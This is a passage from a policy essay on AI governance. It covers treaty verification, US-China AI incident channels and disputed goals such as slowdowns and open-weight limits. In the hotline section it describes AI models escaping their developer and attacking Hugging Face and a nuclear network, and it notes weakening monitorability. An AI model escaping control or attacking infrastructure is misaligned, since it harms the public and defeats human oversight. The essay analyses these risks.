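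She also calls total transparency "a very tall order", since the companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system of outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop, but thinks that anything less than full openness would make it harder to know whether to trust the resulting AI. Her experience is good evidence that selective disclosure is slow and leaves gaps, but not that openness would expose a secret project, whose staff could read the published research and publish nothing themselves.

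Plan A accepts that some cheating would go undetected, because it expects the open projects, with far more compute, to stay ahead. If 1.5% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips stayed hidden, those roughly 300,000 chips could pass the MIRI limit in under three hours. But Plan A estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The plan would be in serious trouble if that estimate were wrong by a factor of five.

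### Why build the tools before there is a treaty?

Supporters of early investment argue that verification tools take years to build, while a political opening may last only months. If leaders decide to negotiate after a serious accident and the tools don't exist, they will have to rely on trust or go without a treaty. Scher and colleagues add that delay makes verification harder, because chips spread and the supply chain may become less concentrated.

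Estimates of how long it would take to develop verification tools are fairly consistent. Harack and colleagues estimate a few years, and Astral Codex Ten estimates one to two years for the tools in Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's author contributed to the plan and has recommended grants to groups building the tools. Lucid's timeline of 18 months for 16 chips suggests that the shorter estimate is optimistic.

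The cost of verification looks small. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on Plan A, estimates in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the initial equipment would cost under $10 billion and that each new data centre would cost 0.1% to 1% more. He and his co-authors give something like Plan A only a 5% to 20% chance, but even a small chance of making such a treaty workable could justify the cost, and the early research needs only a fraction of that money.

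### Objections

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the real obstacles are disputes over who keeps the lead, who gets access to research and who inspects sites linked to the military. Washington may reject a deal that lets China catch up, while Beijing may reject one that doesn't. Another critic of the AI Futures Project's plan points out that it explains in detail how each side would see the other's computing but has no procedure for deciding what to ban.

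Better verification tools can remove a common reason for refusing to negotiate, the worry that the other side would cheat, although they won't produce an agreement on their own. Companies may also want these tools before any treaty exists. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said they would prefer a collective slowdown. Companies that agreed to one would want evidence that their competitors were complying.

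**Governments could use the tools for surveillance or coercion.** The LessWrong draft recommends keeping records so that inspectors can search them again with better software. That would help to catch clever cheats, but a government could also search the records for its critics' chatbot conversations. To discourage either country from abandoning the deal, Plan A suggests that each could hold a "kill switch" for the other's new data centres, or that the countries could build them abroad, where a rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. A state could then threaten to shut down or destroy its rival's data centres in an unrelated dispute. A power meter with no off switch and no access to messages carries much less risk of either surveillance or coercion, which is a reason to fund such tools first.

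**Inspections leak secrets.** MIRI's researchers concede this as well. Hashes and sealed rooms should reduce the leaks, but a rival might have tampered with any device it installs, and the operator needs to be sure that the device sends out only the agreed answer. The risk is greatest at military sites, where a state is most likely to refuse access and a rival most wants it. An agreement could exclude those sites, but they would then be the obvious place to cheat.

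**Better algorithms will make small sites dangerous.** Like a chip registry, a treaty would have to cover ever smaller sites as algorithms improve. If compute needs halve every year, in ten years a run of 10²⁴ operations will achieve roughly what a run of 10²⁷ achieves today, and hidden sites that once seemed harmless will become dangerous. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement concluded that limits on data centres are not enough and that governments should also restrict the spread of AI research. Another replied that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it without the other noticing.

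This is the most serious objection, and supporters of Plan A largely accept it. They treat verification as a way to gain a decade or two for safety research, and the plan includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. The objection also makes early work more urgent, because tools that take three years to build are worth more if the treaty starts while dangerous training still needs a building visible to satellites.

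## Trusted channels between governments and between experts

Before two governments can negotiate limits on AI, their officials need to know whom to talk to on the other side and whether to believe them. The same contacts matter in an emergency, when nobody has time to look for the right person. There are five main kinds of channel.

| Channel | Who takes part | What it does best | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
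| Official talks | Government representatives | Commits governments to something | People keep to prepared positions |
| Mixed meetings | Experts, plus officials attending privately | Lets officials try out ideas without committing to them | Nobody can promise anything |
| Expert-only dialogues | Scientists and former officials | Continues when governments aren't speaking | Leaders may never hear of it |
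| Crisis hotlines | Duty officers and leaders | Carries an urgent message within minutes | Too narrow for complicated questions |
| Networks of testing institutes | Government testers | Compares methods and results on real models | Works mostly among friendly countries |

In a trusted channel, each side knows who is at the other end and whether that person speaks for anyone with power. Both sides keep what they hear confidential, so an official can admit to a problem without it becoming public. The channel also has a record of accurate messages, so neither side has to think well of the other to rely on it. A government can be certain that its rival wants to win the AI race and still believe the rival's alert because the last five were true.

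### The case for building them early

Supporters argue that channels are cheap, take a long time to build, help in a crisis under almost any plan, and must exist before anyone can negotiate a treaty.

Trusted channels cost little, since a staffed line and a few meetings a year are far less expensive than a testing institute. The equipment is quick to install, but political willingness and a record of accurate messages take years to build. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and had it working by the end of August. American and Chinese officials first met about AI risk in May 2024 and took until September 2026 to agree on an incident channel. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore calls for regular contact to begin before there is an emergency.

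Three of the six published plans require international channels, one would benefit from them, and two hardly mention them. A war started by mistake is unlikely to help any plan, but not every list of safe bets includes contact with a rival. Participants at a Washington forum in September 2025 warned that AI could lead the United States and China to misjudge each other. The forum led to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), but the report's policy options include confidence-building only with allies.

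Channels may also be worth having even if no treaty follows. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor. It finds that concern about AI has meanwhile produced modest progress on nuclear risk outside traditional arms control.

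### An accident that looks like an attack

In September 2026, a group of American and Chinese security experts urged both governments to prepare for a crisis that an AI system sets off by disrupting the networks that control nuclear weapons or by starting a military cyberattack. Leaders in either country might have only minutes to judge whether the other was responsible, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that the group proposed putting nuclear systems off limits, keeping major cyberattacks under human control, and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

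Such a crisis could begin like the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, which ended in an attack on Hugging Face. Suppose that the next models to escape break into a network used by China's nuclear forces. Chinese officers can see that the intrusion comes from an American data centre, but they can't tell whether anyone ordered it. They consider an accident and an attack equally likely.

Washington then sends a message that a company has lost control of a model. How far this should reassure Beijing depends on how often Washington would send the same message as a trick. If Washington would send it after 90% of accidents and 60% of attacks, the chance that this was an accident rises only from 50% to 60%. But an attacker would rarely list the servers involved and invite China to block them, because that would end the attack. If Washington would send such a list and invitation after 90% of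 accidents but only 10% of attacks, the chance of an accident would rise to 90%. The two governments need to agree in advance on what an alert should contain, so that the other side can check it.

A hotline can backfire when no message arrives, because the other side may read silence as a sign of attack. On the last set of figures, silence lowers the chance of an accident to 10% if Washington would always know about one. But if the company tells the government in time about only half of such accidents, the chance of an accident after silence is about 38%. A Chinese leader who assumes that Washington would have known and called will be much too confident that China is under attack.

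A channel between governments depends on fast reporting inside each country. California normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and its rules didn't cover the Hugging Face attack. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), proposes a standard definition of a critical incident and a reporting window of about 72 hours. This would help governments learn from each other's failures, but 72 hours is too slow for a leader who has ten minutes to act and needs the developer to have called a duty officer immediately.

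AI can also cause a crisis while it is under human control. American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East in 2026 because an intelligence report described its cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation after they checked the intelligence and found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The story comes from four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN, one of whom said the intelligence report "almost started a war". A hotline might not have helped much, because the Americans would have had to believe China's account of its own cargo.

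### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | An exchange of views, with no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | A new round of talks on AI safety |
| September 2026 | Trade negotiators in New York, then Trump and Xi in Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
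| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Humans should be involved in major military decisions |

The Geneva talks had no second round before President Biden left office. Contact later resumed through trade officials. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese negotiators and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

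Within a week, both governments had announced the incident channel. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Their statements on the channel, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the American one covers "SI incidents" (for "super intelligence") and the Chinese one covers "AI incidents". Neither statement defines an incident. By mid-November neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

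Bessent had more ambitious plans for the dialogue. In remarks prepared for a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Ten days later, back from Shenzhen, he called the understanding on military decisions a major achievement of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also discussed chips and trade in the interview, but it doesn't mention the incident channel.

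The military understanding extends the 2024 one from nuclear weapons to all major military operations, which is a real change. But the word "involved" would also cover an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in two seconds. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

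### Scientists, institutes and panels

The best-known meetings between Western and Chinese AI scientists are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which started near Oxford in October 2023. Later rounds took place in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025. In Beijing, the participants agreed on "red lines", including that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In Venice, they asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. Their statements are not binding, but they show that leading scientists from both sides can agree on a specific danger, which their governments had not done at the time.

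Government testers have their own network, which began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten initial members included the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. In the network's first joint exercise, several institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Such differences could lead two governments to disagree about whether a model is dangerous and to suspect each other of lying. In late 2025, the members renamed the network, replacing "safety" with a reference to measurement, evaluation and science.

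Scientific panels aim to give every government the same account of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which published its first full edition in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created a separate panel of 40 scientists in August 2025, but the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. A panel can tell rivals what researchers know about a risk, but its work takes months and it has no access to secret projects, so it can't replace a hotline or a testing network.

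### Three proposals in November 2026

In November 2023, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks. Neither joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France, Canada and four other countries issued with ten companies on 9 November 2026. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and promised outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The promise to share alerts is the most useful part because three leading developers made it themselves and could start without waiting for the US government.

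On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A week later, Britain proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain says it will pursue the compact as president of the G20 in 2027 (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, which gives the compact an advantage over the Paris Call.

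It will still need American consent. In Shenzhen, President Trump said he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Trump did accept a direct channel to Beijing. For now, bilateral arrangements look easier to get than global ones.

### Will anyone answer?

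Channels between governments tend to fail when relations are bad, which is when both sides need them. China cancelled several military dialogues with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting on AI, China suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. American officials tend to see such contacts as a safety measure, while Beijing has often treated them as a favour it can withdraw.

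The new AI channel is exposed to the same danger because it grew out of trade talks. An American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal could strain relations. The leaders have left the future of their tariff truce to a meeting in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue could easily collapse too. Governments can reduce this risk by running the incident line separately from any negotiation and by supporting expert dialogues that can continue when officials stop meeting.

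A working channel can still have little effect if it doesn't reach the right people. President Lyndon Johnson used the Moscow hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. In his memoir *The Vantage Point* (1971), he judged that the hotline's speed mattered less than its immediate engagement of both leaders and their top advisers. Johnson was assessing his own conduct, in a war that neither superpower wanted to join, but his point suggests that an AI channel could have little effect if it reached only finance ministry officials.

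### Leaks, lies and lost time

Any exchange about AI testing can reveal capabilities. If American testers ask how well a Chinese model resists a particular attack, they disclose that they know of the attack. Former officials quoted in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) support talks partly because Washington would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States. Negotiators can limit what they disclose by discussing test methods but not results, and by leaving out research that makes models more capable. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) cites experts who see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite American accusations that China steals AI technology.

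Deliberate deception is harder to prevent. A government could report small incidents accurately to build trust, then lie about a large one. Checkable details help, as in the example of the escaped model. They help much less with claims about intentions, such as a promise that a new data centre is for civilian use, so the other side would need verification for those.

Expert dialogues vary a good deal in how well they reach decision-makers. *Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, concludes that contacts between Soviet and Western scientists influenced Soviet policy on nuclear tests and missile defences. The scientists had few ways to reach Soviet leaders, but a leader they persuaded could act quickly. This suggests that the influence of a dialogue with China depends more on whether its Chinese members have access to the leadership than on how many people attend.

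Officials do seem to listen to the American and Chinese experts who wrote about AI and nuclear command, whose work helps inform official discussions. The experts called for human control of major cyberattacks in September, and two months later Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in major military operations. The timing is weak evidence of influence, because the experts were building on the principle that Biden and Xi had endorsed in 2024 (The News International, *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI*, 2026), and officials may have reached the agreement without them.

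The remaining objection is that talks let leaders look responsible while they race. GCSP's article argues that aviation and nuclear safety both grew from narrow, practical steps. But these examples are a biased sample, because people forget the dialogues that met for years and produced nothing. A better reply is that outsiders can tell a working channel from a symbolic one. Operators on the Moscow hotline sent test messages every hour, even when there was no crisis. Washington and Beijing could name the offices that staff their AI channel, publish a definition of an incident, and announce how often they run drills, all without revealing any messages.

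## Goals whose effect is in dispute

Informed people disagree sharply about five goals, which some expect to help prevent a catastrophe and others expect to help cause one: slowing AI progress, tightening the rules only in the United States and Europe, limiting open-weight models, supporting safety-minded frontier companies, and running a single government-led project. Goals such as a crisis hotline or a government testing team are much less disputed, because few people expect them to make AI more dangerous.

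### Slowing AI progress

In 2020 Muehlhauser asked whether speeding up AI would help, because growth makes politics less zero-sum, or do harm, because there would be less time to prepare. People who want to slow AI down think the lack of time matters more. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project argues for spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want an international halt. The campaign group PauseAI wants a pause but warns that one "can backfire if it is not done properly".

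Under Plan A from Larsen's group, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, companies would stop in the mid-2030s at AI about as capable as the top human geniuses. They would use the time to have that AI work on alignment, in data centres it couldn't escape from. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." The group expects the economy to boom despite the stop, with GDP potentially doubling every year, according to 80,000 Hours.

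Forethought, a research group that is sympathetic to Plan A, fears that a slowdown could make an eventual disaster much faster, because the plan holds back software while the world goes on building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks, and in 2040 it would take less than a day. A country that broke the deal could also immediately use published algorithms that the deal had banned.

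Plan A tries to prevent this by letting the United States and China each destroy the other's data centres. Forethought doubts that either would do it, because a country that punished a cheat would lose its own data centres in return. It suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb a cheat's data centres without human approval. People who want the deal because they don't trust AI would be hard to persuade of this.

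Forethought also worries that the plan would bring China close to the American frontier. If the deal then failed, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race that followed.

Whether these risks are worth taking depends on how dangerous AI would be without a slowdown. Suppose a deal to slow down is as likely to collapse as to hold. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% without a deal, 2% with a deal that holds and 30% with one that collapses, the deal raises the average risk from 10% to 16%. If the three figures are 80%, 10% and 95%, it lowers the average risk from 80% to about 53%. Forethought leans towards slowing down, but would do it differently.

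People who expect AI to change the world gradually see another drawback to a slowdown. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten says that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters. Some of his readers replied that it would matter, because a slowdown would delay those inventions without any benefit. Alexander also accepts that a delay can last too long, since AI might help prevent nuclear war or a pandemic. He thinks this is a reason to wait decades at most.

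The evidence since 2025 doesn't settle how hard alignment is. Britain's AI Security Institute found that many of the properties people rely on to monitor AI systems are weakening, which suggests that more time would be valuable. Anthropic's models have outperformed human researchers on one open safety problem, which supports the hope that AI could do useful safety research during a pause. But the models were working to raise a score, and nobody has a comparable measure of whether a superintelligence is safe. The political evidence is less encouraging. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies have asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI research, but in November President Trump said he opposed global regulation of AI.

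### Stricter rules in the United States and Europe alone

A slowdown that both superpowers join avoids the danger Muehlhauser saw in Western regulation, that it might shift AI development to less careful and less cooperative countries.

Holden Karnofsky, an influential figure in AI safety philanthropy, leans towards thinking standards help. In 2023 he argued that even loose standards that companies could evade would make them more careful, since breaking a promise brings bad publicity and upsets employees. Governments might then copy the standards into law. He saw a serious risk that standards would slow the more cautious developers and let others overtake them. But he thought the less careful ones might struggle to attract staff and customers, and that the US government could impose rules abroad without a treaty. His examples ranged from soft power to cyberwarfare, though an attack on another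 country's AI projects could itself start a conflict.

Members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, worry more about falling behind China. Asked in February 2025 whether the United States should regulate AI more, its vice chair, Randall Schriver, told Axios that he was not concerned at that point. He said he would worry more if Americans were "complacent and asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

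Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to some of these rules for a different reason. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop certain AI models would fail that test even if China had no AI industry. But they don't oppose regulation in general. A US law passed in 2000 helped online commerce grow by making electronic signatures valid, and they think good AI rules could do the same for AI.

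The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply this test to the dangers they themselves worry about, such as AI that entrenches discrimination. It also argues that people who say "we need to compete with China" often have no specific model of what they mean, and that much of the competition would be military. The armed forces depend on civilian AI companies, so the group expects military concerns to stop the government from controlling those companies even when it should.

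Supporters and opponents of Western rules differ mainly over how far China is behind and whether its developers are less careful. If DeepSeek is right that its V4 model is three to six months behind the best, a rule that delayed American companies by three weeks would leave most of their lead intact, but a six-month delay would erase it. American government tests in 2025 suggested that DeepSeek's safeguards were much weaker than those of American models.

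Nobody has yet tested how much strict Western rules would reduce the American lead in AI. In its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project counted no laws against catastrophic misalignment. California's law has since taken effect without obvious damage to the lead, but it mostly requires companies to publish and report information. It shows that light rules can leave the lead intact, which few people on either side doubted.

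### Limiting open-weight models

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limiting who can get powerful models might help contain a superintelligence. They argue, however, that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, the same limits would make its dangers worse by leaving the market to a few companies. In their view, encouraging open models would help society cope with normal AI but could release a superintelligence that nobody controls.

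They give two main reasons why concentration is dangerous. When many products depend on the same model, one flaw exposes all of them, as happened in the 2000s when computer worms spread through machines running Microsoft Windows. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees have the deep access that safety research needs. They also doubt that limits would work, because knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread. They would rather defend the points where attacks do their damage, for example by restricting access to the materials bioterrorists need.

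The AI industry has adopted much of this argument. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter against banning open weights. Its signatories include Google, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Amazon, but not Anthropic. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of a model once it releases the weights, but they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see. Many signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia, for instance, sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, open or closed.

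On the other side, the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* argues that open-weight models need rules of their own because anyone can easily remove their safeguards, and thousands of versions without them already circulate. The AI Futures Project also questions whether wide availability makes society more resilient. It suggests, by analogy, that a government could cut off terrorists' money after an attack more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It adds that defenders gain nothing from having their own AI if it is misaligned too.

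In 2025, however, the AI Futures Project rejected the choice Narayanan and Kapoor described, calling their argument a "strawman" because few if any safety groups wanted to ban open models and leave companies alone. It expected corporate AI to become dangerous long before open models did, and was happy to deal with companies first. It argued that a treaty under which the United States and China both slowed down would reduce both the risk of misalignment and the concentration of power, and might also help open models catch up with the largest companies.

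Plan A has since weakened that reply because it includes a ban on open weights, though it also regulates companies. In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique of the plan, Kokotajlo wrote that the plan would "still work OK" without the ban. Another participant expected that without it, terrorists would engineer pandemics. A defender of the plan replied that they probably would eventually, but that better defences might prevent the worst outcomes. The critic's main concern was privacy, since a company can run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no government can read the company's conversations without asking for them.

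The central disagreement is whether the spread of dangerous AI or the concentration of power is the greater threat, but recent evidence is more about whether limits on open-weight models would work. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper that looks for a middle path, describes open-weight models catching up with closed ones in only a few months. Chinese developers dominate open-weight AI, so an American or European ban would leave many of the best models available. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, adds that open models help China collect industrial data even if it lacks the best chips for training. A Western ban would do little to stop that data collection, and it could reduce American developers' influence over which models the world uses.

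### Supporting safety-minded frontier companies

If a few companies will hold most of the power, one unusually careful company among them might help. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that such a company could earn money for alignment research, develop safety practices that others copy, and give concerned researchers a place to gain experience and credibility. With a lead of several months, it could also have its AI do an enormous amount of safety work before anyone caught up. He thought the company could avoid speeding up the race much by releasing nothing more advanced than its competitors had.

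He also called the idea highly controversial and acknowledged that many of his readers assumed it did more harm than good. He considered it the trickiest measure in his playbook and the one with the worst possible downside. He saw no failsafe way to judge a company's leaders, because until AI becomes truly dangerous they can always argue that they must move fast now to have influence later. He disclosed that his wife was co-founder and president of Anthropic and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

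The AI Futures Project is much more sceptical. It doesn't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead or to slow down alone. Its best guess is that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the danger and continue because each sees himself as the lesser evil. Even if such a company aligned its AI, a tiny group would control the only superintelligence. Kokotajlo has said that the current plans of Anthropic and OpenAI would concentrate power hugely "or worse". One commenter in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan went further and wanted governments to dissolve the frontier companies.

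Supporters have to believe that a careful company will stay careful when caution puts it at a disadvantage, and companies' conduct since 2025 gives some evidence on both sides. Anthropic dropped its promise to secure its models against state-backed thieves even if its competitors do not secure theirs, but it also described its Mythos model as too dangerous to release. OpenAI delayed Astra for several weeks, but critics accuse it of breaking its published safety framework.

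These cases suggest that a company will accept a delay of weeks for safety, but none shows that it would give up first place. Anthropic is also no longer a follower that could keep pace without making its competitors go faster. Mythos was a frontier model, and news of what it could do gave competitors a target whether or not they could use the model. This weakens the case that Anthropic meets Karnofsky's condition for supporting a company without speeding up the race.

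### A single government-led project

In November 2024, the Commission that Schriver helped to lead called for the government to take charge of the race to acquire AGI through a "Manhattan Project-like program". This was the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress, according to MeriTalk. Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission stressed partnerships with companies but gave no specific investment strategy. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, later said the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, and noted that the Apollo programme had also relied on industry.

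Kuiken mainly argued that Washington should always expect to be surprised by how far China has got, and shouldn't count on its spies for a warning. Asked about losing control of AGI, he said there were "definitely risks along the way" but that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one, which doesn't address whether anyone could control it.

There is also a case for nationalization from the left that has little to do with China. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that oligarchs can't be left in charge of something he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. Some people concerned about safety also think a single project would end the race between American companies and might have time to be careful.

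Critics object to both the race and the centralisation. MIRI's researchers think a national project that races for unilateral control carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The Manhattan Project also produced a weapon that stayed under its makers' control, and nobody can promise the same of AGI. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but calls the instinct to centralise one of the least examined assumptions in the debate. It criticises a handful of companies, but a single state project would centralise AI further.

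Whether such a project helps depends on how close China is and how much people trust the government that would run it. The Commission's members took DeepSeek's advances in early 2025 as proof of urgency, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier since. That supports Kuiken's warning about surprise. It also means an American project would probably face a serious competitor throughout, and so have little time to spend on safety.

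Both sides can cite the US government's conduct in 2026. It has mostly relied on voluntary testing, so it hasn't moved towards taking over the companies. But the National Security Agency reportedly halted AI companies' research on cryptography, which suggests that the state can intervene quickly and may want the most powerful results for itself.

### Four questions beneath the disputes

People who disagree about these goals usually disagree about a few questions common to all of them: how hard alignment is, how close rivals are to the frontier, whether proliferation (the spread of dangerous AI to more people) is a greater danger than concentrated power, and whether anyone will use the time gained well.

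The table gives the answers that favour each goal. The opposite answers count against it, and a dash means that the question matters less.

| Goal | Alignment is... | Rivals are... | The greater danger is... | Time gained is... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI progress | Hard | Far behind, or slowing down too | – | Used well |
| Rules in the US and Europe alone | Hard | Far behind, or equally careful | – | Used well |
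| Limiting open-weight models | Hard | Far behind | Proliferation | Used well |
| Supporting careful companies | Solvable within a short lead | A few months behind | Proliferation | Used well |
| A government project to reach AGI first | Easy | Close | Proliferation | – |

A belief can support one goal and undermine another. Someone who thinks alignment is hard has more reason to slow AI down and less reason to want a government to race for AGI. If alignment is so hard that a few months of work won't solve it, a careful company with a short lead isn't much help either. Someone who fears dictatorship more than terrorism will oppose a single national project and limits on open weights, but may still support a slowdown that many countries share. The AI Futures Project gives weight to both dangers. Plan A has dozens of companies reach the frontier together, partly to avoid concentrating power,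 but it also bans open weights.

The four questions also differ in how people could answer them. Testers can measure how far behind a Chinese model is only if it has been released. Experiments can reveal something about alignment, but perhaps not enough before the decision is due. People with the same evidence can still disagree about whether to fear proliferation or concentrated power, because the answer depends partly on values. People choose how to use the time gained, and a law or treaty can influence that choice, for example by requiring companies to use part of their compute for safety research during a pause.

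### Can a disputed goal be redesigned?

A change in the design sometimes removes much of the disagreement. To address the danger of a fast collapse, Forethought proposes holding back chips and data centres first and letting software improve slowly. If this proved unsafe, governments could allow more chips later, whereas reversing the opposite policy would mean destroying data centres and factories that people had already paid for. One contributor to Plan A thinks heavy limits on compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many futures. But the extra compute in the original plan makes it easier to build AI whose reasoning people can read, and better software is more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects.

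A goal can also be conditional. One reader of Astral Codex Ten who doubts that AI will take off quickly promised to support some international agreements if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10%, put more than 20% of workers out of a job, or caused a proven security threat far worse than those seen so far. He argued that people who expect a fast takeoff should accept the offer, since they think at least one of these things will happen. But they also expect events to move so fast that a treaty negotiated after the first sign would come too late. A condition based on what AI can do inside AI companies would give earlier warning than one based on unemployment.

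A conditional rule suits open weights fairly well. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting open models cautiously for now and being ready to change course, and the AI Futures Project was content in 2025 to deal with corporate AI first. Both positions fit a rule that leaves today's open models alone but requires developers to test a new one for specific dangers before they release its weights. If the model fails, the developer could wait while defenders prepare and vetted researchers study it, perhaps through the well-funded research commons that Konwinski proposes. The rule has to apply before release because nobody can withdraw a model afterwards, and Chinese developers would need to follow it too.

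Western rules become less risky if they cause little delay and apply to every model sold in the West, including foreign ones. Covering foreign models stops careless foreign developers from gaining an advantage with American and European customers, though it doesn't restrain a secret military programme. A funder who is unsure about a safety-minded company can pay for research that its competitors can also use, instead of helping the company grow. A supporter who does want to back the company can insist on commitments that outsiders can check.

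The government-led project is the hardest to redesign, because concentrating effort in one place is both its purpose and its main danger. Congress could give it independent oversight and forbid it to race, which would address some of Ackerman's concerns about private power and some of MIRI's about speed. But the Commission wanted the project in order to reach AGI before China, so it would probably see a version that couldn't race as a different policy.

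## Turning goals into milestones

A conditional rule works only if people can tell when its condition holds. Other goals have a similar problem. A government that promises "better oversight of AI" can declare success whenever it likes, unless it replaces the promise with a milestone that people can check.

### What a useful milestone needs

Outsiders must be able to see whether a milestone has been met, and meeting it should reflect progress towards the goal, not just activity. Each milestone also needs a date or a trigger, and someone who is accountable if it is missed.

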